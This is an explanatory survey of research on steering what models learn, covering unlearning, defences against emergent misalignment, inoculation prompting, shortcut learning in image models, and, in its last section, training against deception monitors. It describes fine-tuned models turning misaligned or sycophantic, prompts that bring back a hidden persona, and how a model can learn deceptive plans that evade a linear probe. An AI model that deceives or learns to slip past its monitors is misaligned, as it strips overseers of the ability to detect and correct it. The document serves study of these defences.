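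The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 512 passages about each removed subject. The modular models recovered little more than the filtered ones did. A method that removes knowledge from a trained model initially appeared to work, but fine-tuning reversed most of its effect. Even filtered models should partly recover with more fine-tuning.

With complete labels, the modules did about as well as a simpler method, which is to train a model without the sensitive subjects, freeze it, and then train a small add-on for each subject. When half the data lacked labels, the modules did clearly better, with a compute ratio for removed subjects of 0.60, compared with 0.85 for either filtering or add-ons. This agrees with the invented calculation above, although the two scales are not comparable.

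Relative to an ordinary model, the removal became more effective as model size increased to 5 billion parameters. Roland and colleagues note in a summary of the work that larger models still knew more about the removed subjects in absolute terms. They call the research preliminary and have not tested how the method interacts with the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Anthropic has not used the method in its production models.

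These tests measure knowledge. A model that knew no virology would be less able to carry out a plan that required it, but might still be disposed to try.

### Penalising drift from the original model

Gradient routing controls which part of a model learns something. A simpler approach lets training change any parameter but penalises changes in the model's behaviour on selected examples. *Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) compared seven methods for preventing unwanted generalisation, including this one.

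In one test, researchers trained Qwen3-8B to give harmful medical advice and tried to keep it from misbehaving on other subjects. They limited themselves to about 300 examples of good general answers. Mixing these into the training data slightly reduced alignment. Giving them more weight improved alignment, but the model then learned the medical task less well.

A *KL penalty* worked better. It penalises the model for moving its next-word probabilities away from the original model's on the 300 good examples, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence described in the previous section. This penalty and direct preference optimisation on pairs of good and bad answers gave the best trade-offs between learning the task and behaving well elsewhere, beating more elaborate methods such as restricting updates to directions associated with earlier safety training. The KL penalty may make better use of a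 few examples than mixing because it preserves the probabilities of all possible next words, not just those in the sample answers.

The other test trained a small model, Gemma-2b-it, on data about greatest common divisors. In some of the data, users suggested an answer and asked the model to confirm it. Their suggestions were always correct, so the data contained no *sycophancy*, meaning agreement with a user who is wrong. Training still made the model more likely to confirm wrong answers, including ones about capital cities and medicine.

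The researchers tried to prevent this using examples that corrected wrong claims about capital cities. The KL penalty again looked promising, but *gradient projection* gave the best result. It removes the part of each task update that points in the same or the opposite direction as the update from the correcting examples. The results varied widely across six training runs, so the ranking is uncertain. Sycophancy about greatest common divisors fell only when the correcting examples covered that subject.

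Both tests measured behaviour, and all the methods still involved some trade-off between learning the task and preventing unwanted generalisation.

### Five defences against emergent misalignment

In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) tested a KL penalty computed on the new training data instead of on separate good examples. This version can stop a model from learning anything very different from what it already does.

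They compared five types of defence on models fine-tuned on insecure code or on bad legal, medical or security advice. The table averages their results for Qwen2.5-7B over the four datasets. The second column gives the rate of misaligned answers to general questions, and the third gives the rate in the subject the model was trained on. A provider permitting narrow customisation would want the rate in the second column to be low and the rate in the third to stay high. The last column comes from a separate, harmless task in which arithmetic symbols had changed meanings.

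| Defence | General questions | Trained subject | Accuracy with changed symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 30.0% |
| KL penalty on the training data | 1.6% | 19.2% | 0.0% |
| Penalty on changes in internal activity | 18.8% | 36.0% | 29.4% |
| Adding an "evil" direction during training | 0.8% | 22.8% | 34.9% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 34.6% |
| Selected good examples | 1.0% | 36.3% | 36.1% |

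The "evil" direction is a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes malicious answers from helpful ones. Developers add it during training, so that the parameters need to change less in that direction, and remove it afterwards. This method worked well in supervised fine-tuning. But when the researchers used it to train a smaller model on mathematics by reinforcement learning, accuracy fell from 66% to 38%, whereas ordinary training raised it to 91%.

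The best overall defence mixed in good examples equal to 5% of the training data. Kaczér and colleagues scored each candidate by

(*L*<sub>mis</sub> − *L*<sub>al</sub>) / (*L*<sub>al</sub> + *ε*),

where *L*<sub>mis</sub> is its average loss under several misaligned models, *L*<sub>al</sub> is its loss under an aligned one, and *ε* is a small constant. High-scoring examples are ones that misaligned models find much less likely. The researchers excluded refusals, which scored highly but made the models less coherent. Choosing examples carefully may explain why mixing worked here but not for Azarbal and colleagues.

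The scores come from single training runs and measure behaviour. Kaczér and colleagues cite Soligo and colleagues (2026), who found that misalignment spread after a short period of further training without the KL penalty. The penalty had prevented the broad change while it was applied, but had not made later training less likely to produce it.

### Naming the unwanted trait

In *inoculation prompting*, developers ask for the unwanted trait during training and stop asking afterwards. They don't hide the trait or block it.

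Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. To teach it only the capitals, they began every training example with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." When the trained model was given new questions without that instruction, it answered in English, often in capitals. When the training instruction was about capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish in ordinary letters.

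The proposed explanation is that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. Suppose a model answers in Spanish 1% of the time without the instruction and 95% of the time with it. For a simple two-way choice, the push towards Spanish is proportional to one minus the probability of answering in Spanish, so the instruction reduces that factor from 0.99 to 0.05. The instruction does not mention capitals, so the model still has to learn them from training.

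The content of the instruction matters. For models trained on insecure code, a prompt that mentioned subtle errors in the code prevented emergent misalignment, but a similar prompt that didn't mention the errors did not. The general instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, including the one about odd tastes. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in each dataset.

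### Prompts that bring the trait back

An inoculated model can still show the trait when a prompt resembles the training instruction. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same formatting as those answers. They then trained models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of these models almost never called themselves Hitler without a system prompt, but nearly always did when given the instruction again.

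The instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the name back at substantial rates. When the inoculation prompt was worded differently, only prompts very similar to it brought the name back. The model's behaviour therefore depended on a new cue, and developers could not easily predict which prompts would contain it.

Mixing in good data can hide misbehaviour in a similar way. When insecure code made up 20% of the training data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on standard questions, but 22.3% of the time when a system prompt asked for answers formatted as code. Training on good data afterwards worked better than mixing it in. After training on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 helpful examples, the rate with the code prompt was 0.41%, though this was still about ten times the rate without the prompt.

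This dependence is weaker after inoculation when the model itself wrote the training answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, using an inoculation prompt. When they used the prompt again after training, 21.6% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned if another model had written the training data, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written it. In a separate experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training data lowered this rate from 18.4% to 3.1%.

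Reinforcement learning usually has both features, which may be why inoculation has worked better there. In Ward and colleagues' number task, inoculation was less effective than routing when every prompt allowed hacking, but equally effective when only half did. Dubiński and colleagues also describe a study at Anthropic by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in which inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% in a production reinforcement-learning setting. MacDiarmid and colleagues measured this without the inoculation prompt, so the figure does not show how the models would behave if a user wrote something similar.

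## Checking whether the shortcut has moved

Inoculation prompting sometimes tied a model's bad behaviour to a new cue, and other restrictions can also shift a model's reliance to a proxy. Most evaluations would miss this shift. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that they mainly confirm that a model avoids known shortcuts and don't check whether it now uses relevant features.

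### Testing one cue at a time

Developers can check whether a restriction has removed a shortcut or replaced it with a proxy by changing one thing at a time in a set of inputs: the forbidden cue, each plausible proxy, and the intended feature. Running these tests before and after the restriction shows which changes now affect the model less and which affect it more. In the three-cue example, the model trained without the shortcut would pass a test for reliance on the shortcut but fail one for reliance on its noisy copy. Developers can use the find-another-explanation procedure to find proxies to test, and the cue-conflict protocol adapts the idea to agents.

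Altered inputs can take a lot of work to make, so it helps to look first at exceptions in the existing data. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a screen that does this for text classifiers. Suppose the word "refund" usually appears in negative reviews. The screen takes the positive reviews that contain "refund" and counts how often the model calls them negative. If the model makes this mistake significantly more often than it does on positive reviews without the word, it may be relying on "refund". Reviews that mention refunds could differ in other ways too, so the screen only selects cues to test with altered inputs.

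### Training with masks drawn by experts

Many researchers check with a saliency map. If the map now highlights the right part of the image, they infer that the model now uses the right features. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues started from this assumption but came to doubt it in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019, revised 2021).

They used images with a mask marking the relevant region, and compared ordinary training with five methods that use the mask.

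- *Masked training* shuffles the pixels outside the region and trains the model only on the shuffled images. At test time, the model sees whole images.
- *ActDiff* shows the network the whole image *x* and the shuffled version *x*<sub>masked</sub>, and adds the penalty *λ*‖*o*(*x*<sub>masked</sub>) − *o*(*x*)‖, where *o* is the activity of an internal layer. The network should therefore respond as if the background were not there.
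- *Adversarial training* adds an adversary, as in the copycat experiments, that tries to tell from the internal activity whether the background was shuffled.
- *GradMask* penalises the input gradient outside the region, using the difference between the outputs for the two classes.
- The *Ross penalty* does the same with the summed log probabilities, as described earlier.

The researchers measured performance by *AUC*, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. It equals the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. A model can score below 0.5 if it relies on a shortcut whose correlation with the disease is reversed in the test data.

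To compare a saliency map with a mask, they selected as many of the map's highest-scoring pixels as the mask contained. They measured overlap as the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If the selected pixels cover a share *s* of the mask, the overlap is *s*/(2 − *s*), so an overlap of 0.33 means that they cover about half of the mask. They repeated the measurement with maps made using input gradients, integrated gradients (which average the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one), and occlusion (which blanks out one patch at a time and records how much the output changes).

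### Crosses, hospitals and camera views

The simplest test used synthetic images with one or two crosses in any position, and the model had to classify each image by the number of crosses. In the 500 training images, those with one cross always had a small box in the bottom left corner, and those with two always had the box in the bottom right. The test images reversed this. Ordinary training quickly led to a test AUC of 0, which means the model relied entirely on the box. Masked training, ActDiff and adversarial training produced models that counted the crosses. GradMask and the Ross penalty stopped the model from relying on the box, but training was unstable and never reached the best performance.

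Across all the runs on these images, models with better maps generally performed better. The masked model was an exception, since its maps still marked the box although it had learned to count crosses.

The next task was to detect an enlarged heart in X-rays from two collections, PadChest and NIH. In training, 90% of the sick patients came from PadChest and 90% of the healthy ones from NIH. The test data reversed these proportions. The mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the image, where the collections visibly differed.

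The third task was to detect pneumonia, with boxes drawn around the affected areas. The shortcut was the camera view, meaning whether the X-rays entered through the patient's front or back. Again, the link held for 90% of the training images and reversed in the test images. In either task, a model that used only the shortcut would have an AUC of 0.90 on the training images and 0.10 on the test images.

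The table gives averages over ten training runs, with overlap measured by input gradients. The "no link" columns come from separate models trained and tested on data where the disease was unrelated to the hospital site or the view.

| Method | Site: AUC | Site: overlap | Site, no link: AUC | View: AUC | View: overlap | View, no link: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
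| Masked training | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial training | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| Ross penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.75 |

When disease was tied to hospital site, masked training gave the highest AUC but did not clearly improve the overlap, which fell slightly on two kinds of map and rose slightly on the third. When disease was tied to camera view, ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, but the overlap fell on all three kinds of map. GradMask produced the best maps on that task but performed no better than guessing.

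An AUC near 0.5 is ambiguous. The GradMask model may have stopped using the view without learning to recognise pneumonia, or it may have used both, with the errors from one cancelling the benefit of the other. These explanations cannot be separated using the test data, because the view and the disease were still linked.

### What the X-ray results support

The methods could harm performance when there was no shortcut to remove. ActDiff lowered the AUC for detecting enlarged hearts from 0.93 to 0.63, with large differences between runs. Masked training reduced pneumonia detection to chance level. Applying such a method as a precaution may therefore ruin a good model.

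The results with a shortcut may also overstate performance. Viviano and colleagues chose each method's settings and when to stop training using validation images with the same reversed link as the test images. Developers usually lack such images. Selecting models this way might also explain why ActDiff did better on pneumonia with the reversed link (0.68) than with no link (0.60), since it could favour models that happened to use the camera view in the direction that helped on the test images.

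Viviano and colleagues list several limits. The samples were small, the training and test data differed greatly, and all the real images were medical. A shortcut can also lie inside the mask. The camera view, for example, changes how the lungs look as well as the shoulders. A network may also learn a filter from the area inside the mask that responds to something outside it, so the map can mark the background even if the network never learned to use it as a shortcut. They therefore call for tests in other settings before anyone concludes that good maps and good generalisation are unrelated.

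Saliency maps can still help find a shortcut. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, trained networks to tell horses from zebras and added watermarks to some of the zebra images. They divided each image into named parts, such as eyes, mane and watermark, and averaged each part's saliency over many images. The watermark stood out once it appeared on about 15% of the training zebras. Adding watermarks to the test images made little difference to accuracy until that share passed 25%.

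These averages gave an earlier warning than accuracy did. But the researchers had told the segmentation tool to look for watermarks, so they did not show that the method finds a cue nobody suspects. The maps are stronger evidence because the researchers did not train the networks to produce particular ones.

### Urban cars and country cars

Viviano and colleagues tied each disease to one known shortcut. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) tests what happens when there are two. It names the problem after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up.

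Each UrbanCars image shows a car on a background, with another object beside it. The model has to classify the car as urban (such as a sedan) or country (such as a truck). In training, the background matches the type of car 95% of the time, and so does the object, which might be a fire hydrant or a cow. The two cues vary independently, so both are misleading in only 0.25% of the training images. The test images contain every combination equally often.

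The researchers compared accuracy on the usual mix of images with accuracy when the background, the object or both were misleading. *Group DRO*, one of the methods they tested, gives more weight in training to the labelled group of images on which the model does worst. The last three columns of the table show the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Training | Accuracy on usual mix | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
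|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO with background labels | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO with object labels | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group DRO with both labels | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |

Correcting for the background more than doubled the loss from a misleading object, and correcting for the object doubled the loss from a misleading background. Three other methods that use labels showed the same pattern. A developer who tested only the labelled cue would have reported success each time.

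Some methods use a model from early in training to infer which images contain a shortcut. These failed because the network learned the shortcuts at different times. After one pass through the data, the network's answers matched the background in 82.6% of the validation images and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were roughly 71%. One such method, JTT, therefore increased the loss from a misleading object when it used the model from the first pass, and the loss from a misleading background when it used the model from the second. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) similarly reports that its measure of how easily a network learns a feature can miss a shortcut learned later than the others.

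Li and colleagues did better with *Last Layer Ensemble*, which trains a separate final layer on each kind of altered image, such as images with swapped backgrounds. Another classifier sets how much weight each layer gets on a new image. The losses fell to 2.1 points for the background, 2.7 for the object and 5.9 for both. The method does not need a label for every image, but developers still have to know which kinds of shortcut to alter.

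### A watermark on cardboard boxes

Li and colleagues also found an unplanned shortcut in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Many training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, so models learned to associate the watermarks with cartons. Adding a similar watermark to every test image lowered the accuracy of a standard network from 76.1% to 49.4%. The average drop across the models they tested was 10.7 percentage points. The watermark also affected models trained on billions of web images, which suggests that collecting more data does not remove a shortcut if the new data contain it too.

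The researchers then retrained the last layer of a network on images altered to remove one shortcut at a time. Altering textures made the network less reliant on texture, but the watermark now raised its accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30. This is weaker evidence than the results on cars, because ImageNet has only 50 test images per class and the six-point increase amounts to three images. The texture change also increased the overall accuracy loss from watermarks by only about half a point.

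### Several shortcuts in transformers

In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) extended this work to transformers. They trained an image model on several versions of a nine-class dataset in which backgrounds, watermarks or both predicted the class. The model generalised worst when trained with only the background cue, better with both cues, and better still with only watermarks. They infer that removing a weak shortcut could leave a model more dependent on a strong one, but they did not measure this directly.

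Their method trains one model with a penalty on confident mistakes, then a second model that learns from the first. Training hides a random 10–20% of the second model's attention positions, which discourages it from depending on a fixed place. On images with misleading backgrounds and watermarks, accuracy rose from 74.2% to 78.7%, with almost no loss on ordinary images. Most of the other methods they tested changed accuracy by less than half a point.

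The text results show why accuracy should be measured separately for each group. The task was to decide whether two questions were duplicates, and the test pairs shared most of their words. Accuracy on pairs that were not duplicates rose from 23.2% to 54.6%, but accuracy on real duplicates fell from 85.2% to 69.8%. The unweighted average of the two groups rose by 8 points, so much of the 31-point gain came from answering "not a duplicate" more often. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method reduces shortcut use but does not eliminate it, and they do not yet understand how several shortcuts interact.

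### Why one cue can keep another from being learned

*Gradient starvation* occurs when a network learns one cue so well that further training does little to teach it others. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) illustrates the idea with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in each position. A network trained on the book can predict every move by following the arrows. Once it does, it has no errors left to correct, so training no longer pushes it to learn chess.

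The following invented example shows the arithmetic. Three cues always agree with the label in training. Two are shortcuts, with strengths 3 and 2, and the third is the intended feature, with strength 1. A logistic model multiplies each cue's strength by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. The probability it gives to the right answer is

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−score)).

Each training step increases a cue's weight in proportion to its strength times (1 − *p*). If the weights start at zero, they stay in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1, so the contributions to the score stay in the ratio 9 : 4 : 1. The factor (1 − *p*) falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.007 when the score reaches 5. By then, training has almost stopped for every cue, including the intended feature. The table shows each cue's contribution at that point.

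| Hidden in training | Strong shortcut | Weaker shortcut | Intended feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.2 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Strong shortcut | – | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Both shortcuts | – | – | 5.0 |

Hiding the strong shortcut lets the model learn both remaining cues better, but the weaker shortcut still outweighs the intended feature. If that shortcut points to the wrong answer, the score is 1.0 − 4.0 = −3.0 and the answer is wrong. The model relies mainly on the intended feature only when it is the strongest cue left.

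*Gradient Starvation* formally defines feature *i* as starving feature *j* if increasing the strength of *i* reduces the trained network's response to *j*. The paper proves that this happens for two coupled features of unequal strength, in a simplified model of very wide networks. It also proposes a remedy, *spectral decoupling*, which penalizes the squared size of the network's outputs. The penalty limits how confident the network can become from one feature, so the others continue to receive a training signal.

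The researchers tested this by training models to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9 in coloured images. Colour usually indicated the answer in training but was wrong 90% of the time at test. Because a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, the best possible accuracy from shape alone was 75%. Spectral decoupling raised test accuracy from about 24% to 68%. But when the researchers removed the digits and left only the colour, the models trained with and without spectral decoupling both scored 9.4%, so both still used colour. The model trained with it had also learned shape, and usually followed shape when the two conflicted.

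Accuracy on misleading images therefore cannot show that a cue has gone. The researchers also used the test conditions to choose the penalty's strength. Li and colleagues tried the same remedy on UrbanCars. It cut the accuracy lost to a misleading object from 11.2 points to 3.6 but hardly changed the accuracy lost to a misleading background.

Removing a shortcut in a late layer may not be enough if the network never learned to represent the intended feature. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) finds that early layers contribute mostly to encoding the misleading feature, while later layers contribute mostly to forgetting the intended one. The balance varies between datasets and network types, so no single layer is always the right place to intervene.

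### Losing a cue that used to help

A second shortcut can do more damage even if the network has learned it no more strongly. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses a logistic model with unlimited data and cues that err independently. A cue that matches the label with probability *ρ* contributes log(*ρ*/(1 − *ρ*)) to the score, whatever other cues are present. A shortcut that is right 95% of the time therefore contributes 2.9, and an intended feature that is right 90% of the time contributes 2.2.

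Suppose there are two such shortcuts, a background and an object, and the intended feature indicates the right answer. A positive score in the table means the model answers correctly.

| Made uninformative in training | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.2 | 2.2 | −3.7 |
| Object | −0.7 | 5.1 | −0.7 |
| Both | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Before the correction, the object happened to outweigh a misleading background. Without the object, the model now fails when the background misleads, even though the background still contributes 2.9. However, the worst score improves from −3.7 to −0.7. Similarly, in the results on cars, correcting for one cue made the model more accurate when both cues misled.

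The model now relies more on the background, by the definition used here, because changing the background alone now changes its answer. But training did not strengthen the background cue. Even in the starvation example, the weaker shortcut was four times as strong as the intended feature both before and after the change.

The table also shows how two shortcuts can hide each other. In the first row, changing either shortcut alone never changes the answer, but changing both reverses it. Developers should therefore change cues in combination and record the change in the model's score as well as its answer. In a test with eight planted shortcuts, Alavi found that counting changed answers detected none of them in three of five training runs. Measuring changes in the score detected all eight.

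Alavi confirmed the main predictions on photographs of birds, where both the background and a watermark indicated the type of bird. Removing the background cue lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading, but raised accuracy on the worst group from 66.5% to 93.4%. With eight shortcuts, removing four lowered accuracy by an average of 42 points on images where only the remaining ones were misleading. Alavi recommends reporting accuracy for every combination of misleading cues, because accuracy on the worst group alone does not show which groups gain and which lose.

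### Restricting the model or changing the data

In the X-ray experiments, training on data in which the cues disagree worked better than restricting the model, though the two can only be compared roughly. When disease was tied to hospital site, the best restriction raised the AUC from 0.70 to 0.77, while training on data with no such link gave 0.93 without any restriction. When disease was tied to camera view, the best restriction gave 0.68 and unlinked data gave 0.76. The test sets also differed, but a model that ignored the site or view should do about equally well on either test set.

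With balanced data, nobody has to mark where the shortcut appears. Drawing sick and healthy patients equally from both hospitals removes the link between illness and the scanner, the exposure and anything else that distinguishes the hospitals, including proxies that nobody has listed. It does not remove links between illness and cues that vary within each hospital.

*Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes a similar remedy for language models that learn from pairs of answers, where the preferred answer also tends to have a misleading feature, such as being longer. Developers add *ties*, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in that feature, and choose the winner at random. The feature then doesn't predict the winner in those pairs. Earlier work had found that adding ties reduces reliance on such features.

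Changing the data can also move a shortcut. Group DRO gives more weight to images in which a labelled cue disagrees with the answer, but it increased the damage from the unlabelled cue. When developers had labels for both cues, it reduced all the losses caused by the cues, although accuracy on the usual mix of images fell by six points.

Artificial examples are cheaper than new photographs, but developers have to check them. In Alavi's experiments on a standard bird dataset, replacing backgrounds with an image generator raised accuracy on the worst group from 74.1% to 80.0%, while exact replacements reached 93.5%. Across the bird and car datasets, only 14–43% of the generated edits that passed an automatic check had changed the type of background. Edits that change the intended feature can also greatly reduce accuracy. When 5% of the training images showed the wrong type of bird for their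 label, accuracy on the worst group fell from 93.4% to 63.4% in the model corrected only for background.

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared data rebalancing with restrictions on the network's internal representations, using handwritten digits, chest X-rays and eye scans. Rebalancing repeated images with rare combinations, such as a disease in the sex where it was less common in the training data. The restrictions kept information about the disease separate from information about the shortcut. Combining the two worked better than rebalancing alone, mainly when the shortcut was strongly linked to the disease.

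If developers can collect or generate cases where the cues reliably conflict, training on those cases is usually the better starting point, because the training signal then favours the intended feature. Restricting what the model perceives is more useful when such cases are rare or dangerous to collect and the forbidden cue is easy to separate from everything the model needs.

### What each test result supports

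The table applies when developers have run the same tests before and after the restriction, on several independently trained models. Training several models matters because the AUC from masked training on the pneumonia task had a standard deviation of 0.16, so one run might have looked like a success and another like a failure.

| Result after the restriction | Reasonable conclusion | What remains uncertain |
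|---|---|---|
| Changing the forbidden cue still changes answers | The model still relies on it, whatever the saliency map shows | How much this matters in deployment |
| Changing the forbidden cue changes scores but not answers | The model still uses the cue, but other cues outvote it | What happens when several cues mislead together |
| The forbidden cue has no effect, and changing a proxy now changes more answers | Reliance has moved to the proxy | Whether the model learned the proxy more strongly or lost a cue that used to outvote it |
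| No listed cue has an effect, but accuracy stays above chance | The model uses something that nobody listed | What that cue is |
| No listed cue has an effect, and accuracy falls to chance | The model has lost the skill | Whether more training or better data would restore it |
| Only the intended feature changes scores and answers | The restriction worked for the cues tested | Unlisted cues, and conditions outside the test |
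| The saliency map improves, but the effects of the cues stay the same | Only the explanation has changed | Whether a stronger penalty would change behaviour |
| The effects of the cues improve, but the saliency map does not | The model's behaviour has changed | What the map is measuring |
| Training runs give different results | The restriction does not reliably produce one outcome | Which outcome a new run would give |
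| An agent keeps its skills and now chooses the intended object over every tested rival | The agent's pursued goal has probably changed, if it chose a rival before | Rival goals that the test did not include |

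## Keeping monitors reliable when training acts on what they read

Targeted tests catch only the problems that developers thought to test for. To find others, developers also use monitors, such as a detector for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. They could also use the detector in training, penalising the model whenever the detector finds such signs. This resembles an explanation penalty, with the monitor's reading in place of the saliency map. If the penalty changes only the reading, the bad behaviour remains and the detector no longer catches it.

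### What the penalty rewards

Many of these detectors are *linear probes*. A probe takes the list of numbers *h* that makes up a model's activity at one layer and computes a weighted sum, with weights fitted to labelled examples. A high score suggests the unwanted behaviour. To train against the probe, developers minimise

*L* = *L*<sub>task</sub> + *λm*(*h*),

where *m* is the probe's reading and *λ* is the weight of the penalty. The second term rewards any change that lowers the reading, whether or not the behaviour improves.

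Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 200 of them deceptive, and the detector raises no false alarms.

| | Deceptive answers | Share detected | Answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 200 | 90% | 180 |
| The model becomes more honest | 20 | 90% | 18 |
| The model becomes harder to read | 200 | 9% | 18 |

A penalty on flagged answers is equally small in the last two rows. If deception helps the model score well on its task, the total loss is lowest in the last row.

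A model can become harder to read without changing its behaviour. Suppose its later layers add two internal numbers, the sum determines whether it deceives, and the probe reads only the first number. If training changes the numbers from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the sum stays the same but the probe's reading falls from 1 to 0. A new probe fitted after training would find the second number. But the model might instead learn to deceive when the two numbers have the same sign and to be honest when the signs differ. No weighted sum of the numbers can separate those cases, so a new linear probe would also fail, although a more flexible detector might work.

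*The Story So Far*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, applies this to hiring. Developers might find the direction in a model's activity that represents race and penalize the model for using it, hoping to make its decisions race-blind. However, a model can represent one concept in several directions, and training can rotate or spread out the representation until a probe for the original direction no longer detects it.

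### The case against training on monitors

The general objection, which Eliezer Yudkowsky made in 2022, is that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly favours aligned thoughts and partly favours unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. Byrnes (2026) quotes the passage in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*.

In 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz named the practice "the most forbidden technique". Mowshowitz's rule is that developers may train on a model's final output, but never on the method that produced it or on the tools they use to analyse that method. Developers rely on those tools to detect misbehaviour, and training on the tools teaches the model to defeat them.

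A commenter on another post, *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (February 2026), explains that developers who train only on behaviour can still check the model's written reasoning and, if that fails, its internal activity. If they train on the internal activity and the bad behaviour seems to vanish, the activity may just have become harder to interpret, and they have nothing deeper to check. The commenter also expects companies to adopt any useful method unless someone has already shown that it makes models harder to read.

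These arguments show that the penalty rewards evasion as well as improvement. Most of the replies concern how much of each a given training method produces, which the arguments do not show.

### Changing desires without changing beliefs

Byrnes accepts the objection for language models, unless interpretability tools become good enough to detect any problematic thought, which Byrnes considers unlikely. But a differently built system, Byrnes argues, could avoid the most obvious version of the problem.

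Compassion can make people distressed at the belief that a friend is suffering, even when the friend is far away. From this, Byrnes infers that the brain's reward system responds to particular activity in a learned model of the world, so learning from its rewards is a kind of training on an interpretability signal. This training does not directly corrupt the beliefs it reads because, on Byrnes's account, the brain stores beliefs and desires in different parts and updates them in different ways.

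As a simplified model, let *b*(*θ*) represent a plan in the belief part of the system, which has parameters *θ*. The desire part gives the plan a value,

*V* = *w* · *b*(*θ*).

When developers add a probe's score to a language model's loss, training adjusts the parameters that produce the activity the probe reads. In Byrnes's design, by contrast, prediction errors adjust *θ*, while the reward, which includes the monitor's reading, adjusts only *w*. The reading *m*(*b*(*θ*)) depends on *θ* but not on *w*, so a bad reading lowers the value the system assigns to the plan without directly changing the monitor's reading of it. This is roughly the opposite of a mask, since the agent still perceives everything and training acts on what it values.

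On 13 February 2026, Byrnes added the qualification that the system may already have two deceptive plans available, one that sets off the alarm and one that does not. The following rewards are invented.

| Plan | Reward for the task | Penalty from the alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Deceptive, sets off the alarm | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Deceptive, avoids the alarm | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

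An agent that only ever tries the first two plans learns to be honest. If it happens to try the third, the reward reinforces that plan, and the agent uses it more often. The agent could also reach the third plan gradually, through plans that partly avoid the alarm. Byrnes still considers the design much less obviously doomed than the language-model version, because the reward cannot directly create the third plan if the belief part does not already contain it.

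Byrnes acknowledges that human compassion isn't fully robust either. Some people find their innate reactions to others overwhelming and learn to avoid triggering them, for example by not making eye contact. They can still work out that someone is angry, but the belief no longer produces the usual reaction.

The larger difficulty is that language models have no known division between beliefs and desires. One commenter suggests using gradient routing to confine the monitor's influence to the parameters responsible for desires, but adds that such parameters may not exist.

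### The case for studying the practice

*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, a post by a Google DeepMind employee, argues that researchers should find out what these methods do, but doesn't claim that companies should use them on their most advanced models. Some goals, such as acting well for the right reasons and not because the model detects that someone is watching, may be easier to specify through a model's internal activity than through its behaviour. All training applies pressure to an imperfect measure of what developers want, and the post's author sees no fundamental reason why this should be acceptable for behaviour and forbidden for internals.

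The author expects the result to depend on what else the model could learn. If a model can do its task only by defeating the monitor, the monitor has to be extremely robust, but if an acceptable alternative exists, defeating the monitor only has to be harder than learning that alternative. The attention penalties in the film-review task failed because the permitted words were useless, which left the model no acceptable alternative to learn.

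It may also matter whether developers refit the probe during training. The author expects that after training against a frozen probe, developers could probably fit a new one that works. Refitting the probe every 100 steps would make the training more effective, but it would also put much more pressure on the model to develop activity that no probe can read. A commenter replied that a model that has moved a concept once will not necessarily make it unreadable, and the post includes no experiment that settles this.

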